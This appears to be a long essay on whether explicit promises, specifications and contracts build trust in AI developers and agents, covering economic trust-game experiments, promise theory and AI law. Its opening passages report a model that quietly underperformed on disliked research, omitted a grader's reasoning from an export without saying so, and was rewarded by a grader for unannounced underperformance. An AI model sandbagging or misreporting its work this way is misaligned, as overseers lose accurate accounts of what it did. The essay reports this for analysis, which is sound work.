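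Astra could be in the wrong without breaching a written clause. A human research assistant who disapproves of a project may refuse to work on it, but may not pretend that the equipment is broken. Researchers understand this whether or not it is in their contracts. Baier, who was not discussing machines, pointed out that when we give someone discretion, they can pass off negligent or hostile work as honest judgement, and so keep our trust and the chance to harm us again.

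There was a written clause. Under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a model should be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction and open about anything it does that a reasonable user might find surprising. It must not covertly pursue goals that affect its work without permission from someone authorised to give it. The August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

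Some of Astra's behaviour plainly broke these rules. A researcher asked it to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary, though any reasonable user would have wanted to know.

Most of the gap remained when OpenAI excluded the runs in which the model visibly decided to withhold help. The rule against covert goals is harder to apply to this remainder, because a model that does worse work without having decided to may not be pursuing a covert goal. Economists would call this rule "not contractible", since nobody can reliably verify whether the model has kept it. The duty to disclose surprising omissions is easier to check because it doesn't depend on motive, but someone still has to notice that the work is missing.

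OpenAI also tried telling Astra to be careful, but the gap grew by 50%. "Be careful" can mean "check your work" or "do less of it". The training may even have worked against the specification. In certain tests, one of the automated graders OpenAI used in training gave somewhat higher marks for underperforming without saying so than for openly refusing or making a full effort. OpenAI couldn't establish whether this had caused the problem.

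### The case for writing some of it down

A specification is useful despite these limits, because it can settle some cases without covering them all. For Baier, the "beauty of promise and contract is its explicitness", since explicitness makes a breach easy to establish. The shop's rules don't cover the customer who was in hospital, but if the agent refuses to refund a faulty toaster, it has clearly broken them and can't defend the refusal as a matter of judgement.

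The same is true of Astra. OpenAI wants its models to refuse only when a rule requires it, and the *Model Spec* leaves room for argument about whether any rule required Astra to refuse the more dubious experiments. There is much less room for argument about whether Astra should have told the researchers what it had left out. On that question people can point to the text, as OpenAI wants them to be able to do when a model surprises them.

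An explicit term can also protect the party at fault. Baier mentions Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, whose bond entitles him to a pound of flesh but no blood. The exact wording saves a man's life there, but a company could use exact wording to excuse an agent that did something harmful that no clause prohibited. This is a good reason for OpenAI to require its models to follow the spirit of their instructions, although that requirement makes breaches harder to prove.

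A written clause does not guarantee better behaviour either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes a November 2026 system card, according to which the two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Still, a developer that has written down what an honest report must contain can count the omissions, and its users can ask why they increased.

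## Experiments on whether stating expectations builds trust

Counting how often a model breaks a written rule doesn't show whether the rule makes people trust the model more, or with better reason. Economists have studied a similar question about people by letting strangers make promises and contracts with each other, then observing what they do with real money.

### Who makes the promise

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) ran a trust game with 230 pairs of participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In the basic version, player A could play safe, which gave both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up 1. If A got nothing, A never learned whether B had cheated or the roll had been unlucky. Similarly, someone whose AI agent reports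 that it found no cheap flights may not know whether it searched properly or there were none to find.

If B rolls, A gets $10 on average, so trusting B pays only if B is more than 50% likely to roll. Without messages, 25 of 45 As trusted (56%) and 20 of 45 Bs rolled (44%). In another group, where Bs could first send A a non-binding written message, 31 of 42 As trusted (74%) and 28 of 42 Bs rolled (67%). When the researchers raised the safe payment to $7, people trusted and rolled less often, but messages roughly doubled both rates.

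Promises seem to have made most of the difference. Of the As who received a promise, 79% trusted, compared with 37% of those who received some other message or none. But the Bs chose whether to promise, so those who did may have been more cooperative to begin with. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure to check whether people had kept their promises only to protect their reputations. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

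Charness and Dufwenberg also tried letting A write to B, but this made no significant difference, and only 39% of Bs rolled. Statements increased cooperation only when they came from the person who had to perform. Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent, like A's messages, came from the person who had to trust. The comparison is imperfect because agents, unlike B, are built to follow instructions.

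The form of the promise mattered too. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, ran the $5 game with 96 new participants, but B could send only a printed sheet reading "I promise to choose Roll" or a blank one. Of the 48 As, 25 (52%) trusted B, about as many as when no messages were allowed. Bs chose Roll 58% of the time. The promise was explicit and came before A decided, but it did not increase trust.

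The instructions for the printed sheets said that the promise was not binding, whereas in the earlier experiment the researchers usually said so only when answering questions. That may explain part of the difference. It also makes the printed sheet fairly similar to an AI company's consumer terms, which have standard wording and disclaimers.

### Is it the promise or the expectation?

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt. Suppose that B thinks A expects a roll with probability τ. By taking the $14, B would deprive A of an expected 10τ dollars. If B's sensitivity to guilt is γ, B will roll when

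14 − γ × 10τ < 10.

If B's γ is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, taking the money is worth 14 − 3 = 11 dollars to B, more than the 10 dollars from rolling. If a promise raises τ to 0.8, taking the money is worth only 14 − 4.8 = 9.20 dollars, so B rolls. On this theory, a promise works only by raising expectations, and any other way of raising them would work as well.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs of students exchanged messages, most of which included a promise to roll. A computer then picked one student in each pair to decide, and gave half of the deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received. The partners didn't know about it, so they had the same reason to expect a roll either way.

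Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time for the person they had promised. They rolled 54% of the time for a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else, hardly more than the 52% for a new partner who had received no promise. Yet they thought that new partners with someone else's promise had about the same expectations as the people they had promised.

This supports Hawley's view that a commitment is more than an expectation. It also counts against using "contract" for whatever a user expects, as Jacovi and colleagues do. But Vanberg measured whether people kept promises, not whether their partners trusted them, since the partners had no decision to make. The students also differed from Wei, Shen and colleagues' AI agents, which treated promises they hadn't made as their own.

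### Binding contracts and imposed minimums

A binding contract protects people better than a promise, but it may leave them with less trust if the contract ends. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a 2002 experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan. One player could keep $8 or pass it to a second player, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the $24 equally or keep $20 and return $4.

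Some participants learned that the other player had chosen a binding contract. After two rounds, they learned that the other player had rejected it, and the share who passed the money on fell from 100% to about 40%. Among participants who never had contracts, about 86% passed it on at the start, and that share didn't fall in the third round.

A player with a binding contract was choosing between $8 and a certain $12, so the 100% does not measure trust. The better comparison is between the 40% who trusted after losing a contract and the 86% who trusted without ever having had one. Malhotra and Murnighan explain the difference by saying that people with contracts credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour. Kuwabara cites several other studies in which enforcement similarly undermined cooperation. But the participants who lost a contract also had a new reason for suspicion, because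 a partner who rejects a contract may be planning to cheat. Customers would likewise have doubts about a company that withdrew a guarantee, even if the guarantee had never weakened their trust.

Requirements can also put off the people who have to meet them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) let one player set a minimum level of performance for another. Most of the controlled players did less as a result, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) report that later studies in different countries have found different shares of people who dislike control, and have reached different conclusions about whether its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. An email agent is presumably unlikely to resent being told to ask before deleting anything, so this is a weak reason to avoid setting limits for software.

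### An agreement that both sides asked for

The experiment closest to an explicit, prior agreement is Kessler and Leider (2012), in *Norms and Contracting*. Pairs of strangers played one of four games, in which each player could pay a cost to benefit the other. In one of the games, a player who chose x while her partner chose y earned

20 − 2x + 6y,

where x and y were whole numbers from 0 to 10. If both chose 0, each earned 20, and if both chose 10, each earned 60. But if one chose 10 and the other chose 0, the generous player earned nothing and the selfish one earned 80.

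Before playing, each person said whether she wanted each of three contracts: an enforceable minimum (usually 1 in this game), a "handshake" in which both players agreed to choose 10 but nothing forced them to, and a combination of the two. A random draw decided which contract was available, if any, and in the main version it took effect only if both players had asked for it. Kessler and Leider mostly compared people who had asked for all three, which ruled out the possibility that handshakes seemed to work only because nicer people wanted them.

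Handshakes made people substantially more cooperative in all four games, and the most effective contract always included one. Adding the enforceable minimum often helped little, but it did harm in only one game. Harm may have been rare because the minimum applied to both players, so neither had reason to feel insulted.

This is good evidence that people act differently once they have agreed to something, even if nobody can enforce it, but it is weaker evidence about trust. In the game above, choosing 10 costs a player 20 units whatever her partner does, so she may be keeping the agreement without expecting her partner to.

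Agreed terms can also fail completely. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, set up markets in which seven employers made offers to ten workers over fifteen rounds. In each offer, the employer promised a wage and asked for a level of effort. The terms were therefore explicit, and workers accepted them before starting work, but they could always do less than asked.

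The researchers varied the employers' trust by first showing them real choices made by either trustworthy or untrustworthy workers in earlier sessions. They also varied what stood behind the terms:

- When wage promises weren't binding and nobody could recognise anyone from earlier rounds, employers rarely paid what they had promised. Workers soon noticed and put in little effort. The employers' initial trust made no difference.
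- When wage promises were binding, trusting employers offered more and got more effort, but this didn't pay on average and their offers gradually fell.
- When employers could also keep track of how workers had performed, trusting employers paid high wages to workers with good records. Both sides gained, and the gains lasted until close to the end. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start and gained little from the better contracts.

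An explicit agreement that both sides had accepted was therefore not enough to support trust. Records made trust profitable, but in these three settings employers had records only when wages were binding, so the experiment can't show what effect records would have had alone.

### Telling people about an AI system

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments that varied the accuracy laypeople were told a model had achieved on test data and the accuracy they then observed in practice. The researchers measured how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's, and asked how much they trusted it. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on what people observed.

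People thus used the stated accuracy as one piece of evidence among others. Nobody had promised that the model would stay that accurate, so a participant who saw it do worse could complain that the figure was misleading, but not that anyone had broken an agreement. Also, changing a prediction to match a model's is a measure of reliance, and Everett and colleagues note that other researchers call the same behaviour persuasion. Questionnaires have a related problem, since many combine answers about whether a system is reliable and whether people trust it into one score.

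*Misplaced Trust* (2020) observed that researchers had proposed giving users information about a model and its performance, but that no conclusive experiments had shown whether this helped, or which users it helped. According to Everett and colleagues' 2026 review, evidence is still mixed on a related idea, making a model's reasoning easier to interpret.

Telling people the truth can make them cooperate less. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate than if both cheat. Participants played against a person or a bot, and the researchers either told them truthfully which it was or lied. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they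 were playing against a bot.

This disclosure covered what the partner was but not how it would behave. Participants might have responded differently if the researchers had also described the bot's strategy. Even so, a company that tells users the truth about its system may get less cooperation from them, however well the system behaves. This doesn't justify hiding the truth, but a fall in cooperation after a disclosure doesn't necessarily mean the system deserved less cooperation.

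Yasseri and colleagues also report that people feel less guilty about exploiting machines than about exploiting people, and may expect a machine to cooperate without feeling obliged to do the same. If so, results about promises between people may not apply to agreements with AI systems. Some researchers have put an AI system in B's place in a trust game, but Everett and colleagues point out that an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, so the amount it gives back may be a poor measure of its trustworthiness.

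### What people say they mean by trust

Surveys can show whether people think of trust as an agreement, though not what they would do at their own risk. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, surveyed 157 people from 25 African countries who worked with or studied AI. Most had links to workshops on trust and AI in Namibia or Ghana, so the sample doesn't represent the continent. In one question, which didn't mention AI, the researchers asked respondents to describe briefly what trust meant to them.

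Many people mentioned someone doing what they had promised, or what others expected of them. They also mentioned honesty, good intentions, feeling safe, and time spent getting to know someone. Some referred to tacit agreements. One man said that being trusted meant having the ability and goodwill to meet expectations and, if he failed, giving reasons and trying to limit the damage. A developer could do all of that without negotiating any terms.

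The survey also asked how far people would trust AI in particular settings. Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 said they would trust an AI system used by their local doctor or in a national hospital. Only 16 of the 46 living elsewhere said so. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that "local doctor" may bring to mind someone with whom people have a long-standing connection. If so, people's relationship with a doctor leads them to trust the tools the doctor uses. But the survey didn't test this explanation, and greater awareness of bias in medicine may also have made respondents outside Africa more wary.

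The answers count against the constitutive reading, that trust can't exist without an explicit agreement, at least as an account of how these people use the word "trust". They can't settle whether trust is better founded when there is an explicit agreement.

### Separating an agreement from information

None of these experiments separates the effect of an explicit agreement with an AI developer from the effect of information about how the developer's system performs.

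| Experiment | What people were told or agreed | Accepted by both sides? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg | B's promise | No, A only received it | Trust at A's own risk, and promise-keeping |
| Vanberg | A promise to roll | Not required | Promise-keeping |
| Kosfeld and Falk | A minimum set by one player | No | Performance |
| Kessler and Leider | A handshake, a minimum or both | Yes, in the main version | Cooperation |
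| Bartling and colleagues | A wage and a level of effort | Yes | Wages, effort and gains from trade |
| Yin and colleagues | A model's accuracy on test data | No | Reliance and reported trust |

An experiment that did separate them might look like this. Researchers recruit 1,200 people and give each of them some money, a full inbox and an email agent. Participants can sort the mail themselves or hand it to the agent. If they hand it over and the agent asks before deleting anything, they gain $2, but if it deletes without asking, they lose $8. When the chance that it will ask is p, handing over the inbox pays on average only if

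2p − 8(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 0.8. Half of the participants get a reliable agent, which asks 95% of the time, and half get an unreliable one, which asks 60% of the time. Half of each group see how their agent did on 100 earlier inboxes.

The researchers then randomly divide participants again, into three groups. One receives nothing more, one reads a notice that the agent is supposed to ask before it deletes anything, and one signs an agreement with the agent's operator that contains the same sentence. Participants know the assignment is random, so an agreement is no sign of a better agent. The operator pays nothing for a breach, because compensation would make it safer to hand over the inbox. Each participant decides only once, because after a few rounds everyone would have the agent's record to judge by.

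The researchers record who hands over the inbox and how likely each person thinks it is that the agent will ask before deleting anything. If it deletes something without asking, they find out whether the participant feels wronged or merely disappointed. If people who signed feel more wronged than people who read the notice, even though both groups had the same expectations, the agreement has an effect that information alone doesn't.

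The evidential reading, on which people need an agreement to trust on good grounds, depends on whether participants can tell the agents apart. The results might look like this:

| What participants have (invented figures) | Hand over to the reliable agent | Hand over to the unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a record nor an agreement | 40% | 40% |
| An agreement only | 60% | 60% |
| A record only | 80% | 20% |
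| A record and an agreement | 85% | 25% |

These figures would count against the evidential reading, because people with a record alone would distinguish reliable agents from unreliable ones as well as people who also had an agreement. The agreement would only make people more willing to use either kind of agent, and those with an unreliable one would lose $2 on average each time they handed over an inbox. This would also weaken the practical case for asking developers to supply agreements without records.

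The evidential reading would have more support if people with only a record often misread it because they didn't know which behaviour to look for, while people who had also signed an agreement didn't misread it as often. But the researchers would then have to compare the people who had signed with those who had the record and the notice. If both groups chose equally well, users would need a clear specification, but it wouldn't matter whether they had agreed to it.

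## What developers owe, and why

An agreement can change what a developer owes users, even if it gives them no better reason to trust the system than a clear specification does. Suppose a company's email agent has always asked for approval before sending anything, and the company wants to drop this step next month. If the company promised users that the agent would ask, it has to keep the step or get their permission to drop it. If it never promised this but its advertising gave them that impression, it may only have to warn them in time. Whatever it told them, it has to take care that the change doesn't hurt anyone, including people who have never heard of the agent.

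### Promises

When a company promises people something, it owes them that thing until they release it from the promise, and doing its best is not enough. In the common law of contracts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*, someone who breaks a contractual promise is liable even if she took reasonable care. She must also compensate the other side for what it expected to gain, not just what it lost.

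Anyone can criticise a person who breaks a promise, but only the person she made it to can forgive her. As van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, any apology or reparation must also go to that person. If a company breaks a promise to keep its users' mail private, a newspaper can condemn it, but the company owes its apology to the users.

T. M. Scanlon explains this by the assurance a promise gives the person who receives it. That person wants to be reasonably certain that something will happen, mainly because she wants it to happen and not just for her peace of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises sets out the six conditions of his Principle F, which apply to the email agent roughly as follows. The company intentionally leads a user to expect that the agent will ask before it sends anything. It knows that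 she wants to be sure of this, it is trying to make her sure, and it has good reason to think that it has succeeded. She knows all this, and the company knows that she knows. Even if it never used the word "promise", the company must then make the agent ask unless she consents to a change or there is some special justification.

She needn't have acted on the expectation, either. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (Pomona College, 2023) describes an example of Scanlon's in which a man asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently without the promise, but he could still complain if the other person told the story. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson disagrees. She thinks a promise invites people to plan around it, and breaking it wrongs them only if they lose something as a result. Scanlon's view seems better for promises about privacy,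 since a user who would have signed up without the promise can still object when the company reads her mail.

Critics say Scanlon's account is circular. The user expects the agent to ask because the company has an obligation to make it ask, but the company has that obligation only because she expects it. Scanlon replies that it is also wrong to try to mislead people about one's intentions. If the user thinks the company takes this seriously, she can infer that it intends to keep the approval step, so her expectation has a separate basis. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, defends the theory but thinks this reply needs revision. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace prefer to start from the social practice of keeping promises, which obliges the company before anyone expects anything. On either account, as Baier held, a promise can reassure the user only if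 she already has some trust.

A promise can also bind a company that nobody trusts. In *Promising by Normative Assurance* (Passi, 2023), an unreliable friend called Abe promises to help an artist install a painting. The artist accepts the promise without believing it, and starts to count on Abe only later, when he proves reliable in other ways. If Abe doesn't turn up, he wrongs the artist, although Principle F doesn't apply because the artist didn't expect him to come when accepting the promise. Passi concludes that a promise assures people that breaking it would wrong them, not that the promisor will keep it. Similarly, a user who accepts a privacy promise without believing it can still hold the company to it.

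### Expectations without a promise

Scanlon argues that people can wrong each other by raising false expectations even if they have made no promise and share no customs. In one of his examples, two strangers stand on opposite banks of a river. The man's spear has landed on the woman's side, and her boomerang on his. He leads her to expect that he will return the boomerang if she throws back the spear, but once he has the spear, he walks away.

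His behaviour breaks Scanlon's Principle M, which Lee (2010) quotes in *Scanlon's Principle M*. It prohibits getting people to do something by leading them to expect a favour in return that one does not intend to do, if one can foresee that they will lose a lot as a result. Principle D also covers honest carelessness, because it requires people to take care not to give others false expectations that could lead to serious loss. Principle L requires anyone who has given such an expectation, on purpose or carelessly, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. According to Pomona College's notes, only Principle F requires people to do what they led others to expect. Under the other principles, a warning or compensation can be enough.

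Suppose a company offers a free agent that claims compensation for delayed flights, and the agent misses the deadline for two customers who were each due $400. The first had turned down another service that would have got her the money for a $60 fee, so relying on the company cost her $340. The second would have forgotten to claim on his own, so he lost nothing by relying on it. If the company promised to file the claims, it owes each customer $400. If it only gave them the impression that it would, it owes the first $340 and the second nothing.

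It can be hard to distinguish promising to do something from giving the impression that you will do it. In *Limited Assurance*, Lewinsohn (2021) imagines a high-school student, Jacob, whose father fears he will enlist in a war. Instead of promising not to, Jacob sincerely explains why he doesn't want to. He thinks the war is wrong, his shins hurt, and he plans to go to university with his partner. His father stops worrying. Later the relationship ends, Jacob finds boots that protect his legs, a friend dies in battle, and he decides to enlist. Principle F implies that he owes it to his father not to enlist, because he deliberately reassured him. Lewinsohn thinks this implication is wrong, since Jacob never promised.

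Companies often reassure people the way Jacob did. For example, a company might explain that it has no reason to read its users' mail because it makes its money from subscriptions. If it later starts to sell advertising, it gains a reason to read the mail. On Lewinsohn's view, the company hasn't broken its word. But it knows that people handed over their mail partly because of what it told them, so by Principle L it should warn them and let them delete their mail before anything changes. Users who want more than a warning have good reason to ask for a promise.

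### Duties to people who expect nothing

Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wheel on his new Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick, and Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. New York's highest court still held Buick responsible in 1916. Under the court's rule, as given in Open Casebook's *Duty*, a manufacturer must make a product carefully, "irrespective of contract", if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life when made carelessly and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it.

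Many companies now build products on other companies' AI models, much as Buick built cars with another company's wheels. By the reasoning in MacPherson's case, they can't excuse a dangerous product by saying another company made the model. They also owe care to people who never chose the product, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car.

This duty covers more people than a promise does but requires less of the developer. A developer that took reasonable care has met it, even if someone got hurt. Courts have also been more reluctant to make companies protect strangers from purely financial losses than from physical injury, partly because one mistake can cost many people money.

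These are the duties of a company that sells an email agent:

| Ground of the duty | To whom? | What must it disclose? | What must it keep or correct? | What must it compensate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It promised that the agent would ask before sending | The people it promised | Any breach they couldn't discover themselves | The approval step, until they agree to drop it | The difference between what they got and what it promised |
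| It gave the impression that the agent would ask | The people who got that impression from it | A change of plan, early enough for them to act | The false impression, but not necessarily the approval step | What they lost by relying on it, if it didn't warn them |
| It put the agent into use | Anyone the agent could foreseeably harm | Dangers that careful design can't remove | A reasonably safe product, including repairs after release | Harm that its carelessness caused |

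### Laws that hold developers to what they say

Some laws turn a company's own description of its product into a standard it must meet. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The provider must state the system's intended purpose and supply instructions for use, covering matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The Act counts advertising as part of the stated purpose, so a provider can't advertise a system for one job and limit it to another in the manual. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, so a loan applicant might never see them.

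Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, explains how this works over time. The provider assesses the system against its purpose and the Act's requirements before selling it, monitors it afterwards, and has to assess it again after a "substantial modification". Ferrario wants providers to state purposes in more precise, testable terms. In one of his cases, a vendor offers two airports face-recognition systems that are equally accurate, but charges much more for the faster one. The authorities see no difference that matters, since the passengers are queuing anyway, but the vendor insists that these are different products. Including the required speed in the stated purpose could have settled the argument beforehand.

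In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. This applies even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone and the consumer never agreed to anything. The rule therefore resembles Scanlon's Principle D more than a contract.

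California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework or for misleading people about whether it does. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety frameworks. Such a framework is a legally binding specification, which the developer must follow even though nobody outside the company has to accept it. The developer answers to the state for it, not to individual users.

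### Safety that people are entitled to expect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and considers a product defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". This doesn't depend on what a company has stated, though courts have to consider how the company presented the product, as well as how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can go on learning after its release. The word "entitled" is important because people who had become used to careless email agents might predict carelessness but could still be entitled to something better.

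Anyone who suffers a kind of harm the directive covers can claim, whether or not they bought the product. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of data not used for work. It would not help Katie Jacobs Stanton, whose assistant sent a harmless message without asking, or Jake Moffatt, who lost only money. Someone in Europe whose agent deleted her personal mail might have a claim, though not against people who developed the agent as free, open-source software outside any business. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of new AI models may well try this defence.

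Much of this law is very new. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, as Legal 500 explains in *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The position in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Law | What it holds developers to | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency rules | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
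| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The stated purpose and instructions for use | No. It will from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims, as reasonable consumers understand them | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's published framework | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's published framework | No. It will from 1 January 2027 |
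| EU Product Liability Directive | The safety that people are entitled to expect | No. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 |

EU countries also have to write the Product Liability Directive into their own laws. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still hadn't published a draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

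### What companies did about their voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

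They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. For each company and each test, two of the researchers separately decided whether the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had passed. They ignored leaks and news reports. The whole team discussed any disagreements.

On average, companies passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had the least time, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, and the average was about 17%. No company passed the test on helping citizens understand AI.

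A zero doesn't show that a company broke its commitment. The companies had agreed to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it guards its models. Some high scores mean little too. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed automatically because they had no models that generated either. The scores show how little an outsider could check at the end of 2024, and they don't cover what the companies have done since.

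It is also unclear who could complain about a breach. The companies made their commitments to the White House under an administration that left office in January 2025. If they made these promises to that administration, the public was in the position of the parent who counts on a promise to her daughter. If they made them to the public, no official could release the companies from them.

### Terms too vague to break

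In one of the White House commitments, companies promised "generally" to empower their safety teams, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues found it hard to say what would count as failing to do so. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse there. The two scorers agreed on only 363 of the 480 decisions (about 76%), and vague wording was one of the main reasons they disagreed on the rest. If two researchers reading the same documents disagreed this often, the companies can hardly have known exactly what they were signing.

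The original commitments also covered only models more powerful than any available at the time. A company that released a model slightly weaker than the best one on the market could say that the commitments didn't apply to it. In September the White House changed the wording for the new signatories, so that each company's commitments covered models more powerful than its own best.

Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. An email company that says it "takes steps to protect your inbox" could point to almost anything as a step. If it instead says that its AI agent won't send a message until the user approves it, one message sent without approval would prove a breach.

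But vague wording doesn't always protect a company. A promise binds the company only to its terms, whereas Scanlon's other principles concern what the company led people to expect. A vague slogan beside a picture of a padlock can create quite definite expectations. For the same reason, a company can break US rules on deception without saying anything precise enough to be a promise.

### Terms that one side can change

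In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people can't have obligations to themselves, because whoever can impose such an obligation can also cancel it. A company that reserves the right to rewrite its terms whenever it likes is close to this position, since each version binds it only until it chooses to change it.

Under Principle F, the company can drop the approval step only if the user consents. Many companies treat continued use as consent. Whether this is good enough depends on how easily users can refuse. The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that a person must be free to turn down a promise, without force or deception, and the same should apply to giving one up. A user is free to refuse if she hears about the change a month ahead and can take her mail elsewhere, but not if she finds out afterwards or if her employer has chosen the product.

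A company does worse still if it changes its terms for information it already has. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers. It later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. They could no longer refuse, because they had already handed over the information.

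A developer can also change a system without changing the terms. In one of Ferrario's cases, an AI system sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it nightly for about a month and adds new fairness rules, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but some clinicians no longer trust it. The AI Act's rule on substantial modifications exists for cases like this. It requires a new assessment but not the clinicians' agreement to the changes.

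SB 53 lets a developer change its safety framework without anyone's permission, but the developer must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. This is closer to a duty to warn than to a promise. Critics can then object, although the change may already have taken effect.

### Promising too much

*Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes Hawley's view that a trustworthy person ensures that her "commitments do not outstrip" her actions. Developers can easily fail to do this even when their commitments are sincere, because they can't fully predict what their models will do.

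Suppose that a company promises that its agent will never delete mail without asking, and that the agent gets this right in 99.99% of sessions. With a million sessions a day, the company breaks its promise about

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

times a day. It would do better to promise things that it controls. It could publish the failure rate, keep deleted mail for 30 days so that users can recover it, and pay them for anything they can't get back. This promises less about the agent but leaves the user better protected.

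Some companies promise results they haven't tried to check. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission charged DoNotPay over a chatbot the company had advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the Commission, DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Even if its staff had sincerely believed in the product, they would have broken Scanlon's Principle D by not testing it.

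Penalties for broken commitments also give companies a reason to commit to less. Since California can fine a developer for not following its own framework, a cautious lawyer will advise the developer to write a modest one. Hawley saw this kind of over-caution as a vice too. SB 53 limits it by listing topics that every framework must address, but the developer still decides how demanding its commitments are on most of them.

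### Do explicit terms just shift the risk?

One objection to asking developers for explicit terms is that they will write them to protect themselves, as the major AI companies have already done by putting the risk on users. Scanlon's theory may seem to allow this. As Thomsen explains, people can avoid the obligation under Principle F by saying something like "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind." Scanlon thinks giving this warning is so easy that nobody could reasonably object to the principle. The warning is fair between friends, because the friend hears it and adjusts her plans. But a company can put the same warning in terms that few people read, while still telling them the opposite on its home page. The warning then hasn't changed what they expect, so on Scanlon's principles it shouldn't excuse the company.

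Defenders of explicit terms can reply that leaving terms unstated shifts even more risk to users, because someone who doesn't know what an agent will do can't compare it with others, take precautions or prove that it has malfunctioned. This is a good argument for stating how the agent will behave, but a much weaker one for stating who pays when something goes wrong. If a contract doesn't mention liability, ordinary law applies, and it will often be more favourable to the user than a $100 cap.

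Similarly, a company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. Warnings can't make a defective product safe either, according to Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive*. But courts consider explicit instructions when they decide what safety people could expect, and can award less to someone who was partly at fault. If a company clearly tells users to back up their mail before they connect the agent, a user who ignores this may have to bear part of the loss. That seems fair if the instruction was easy to find and follow, but it would be unfair to sell an agent for unattended use and then tell users in the manual to watch it constantly.

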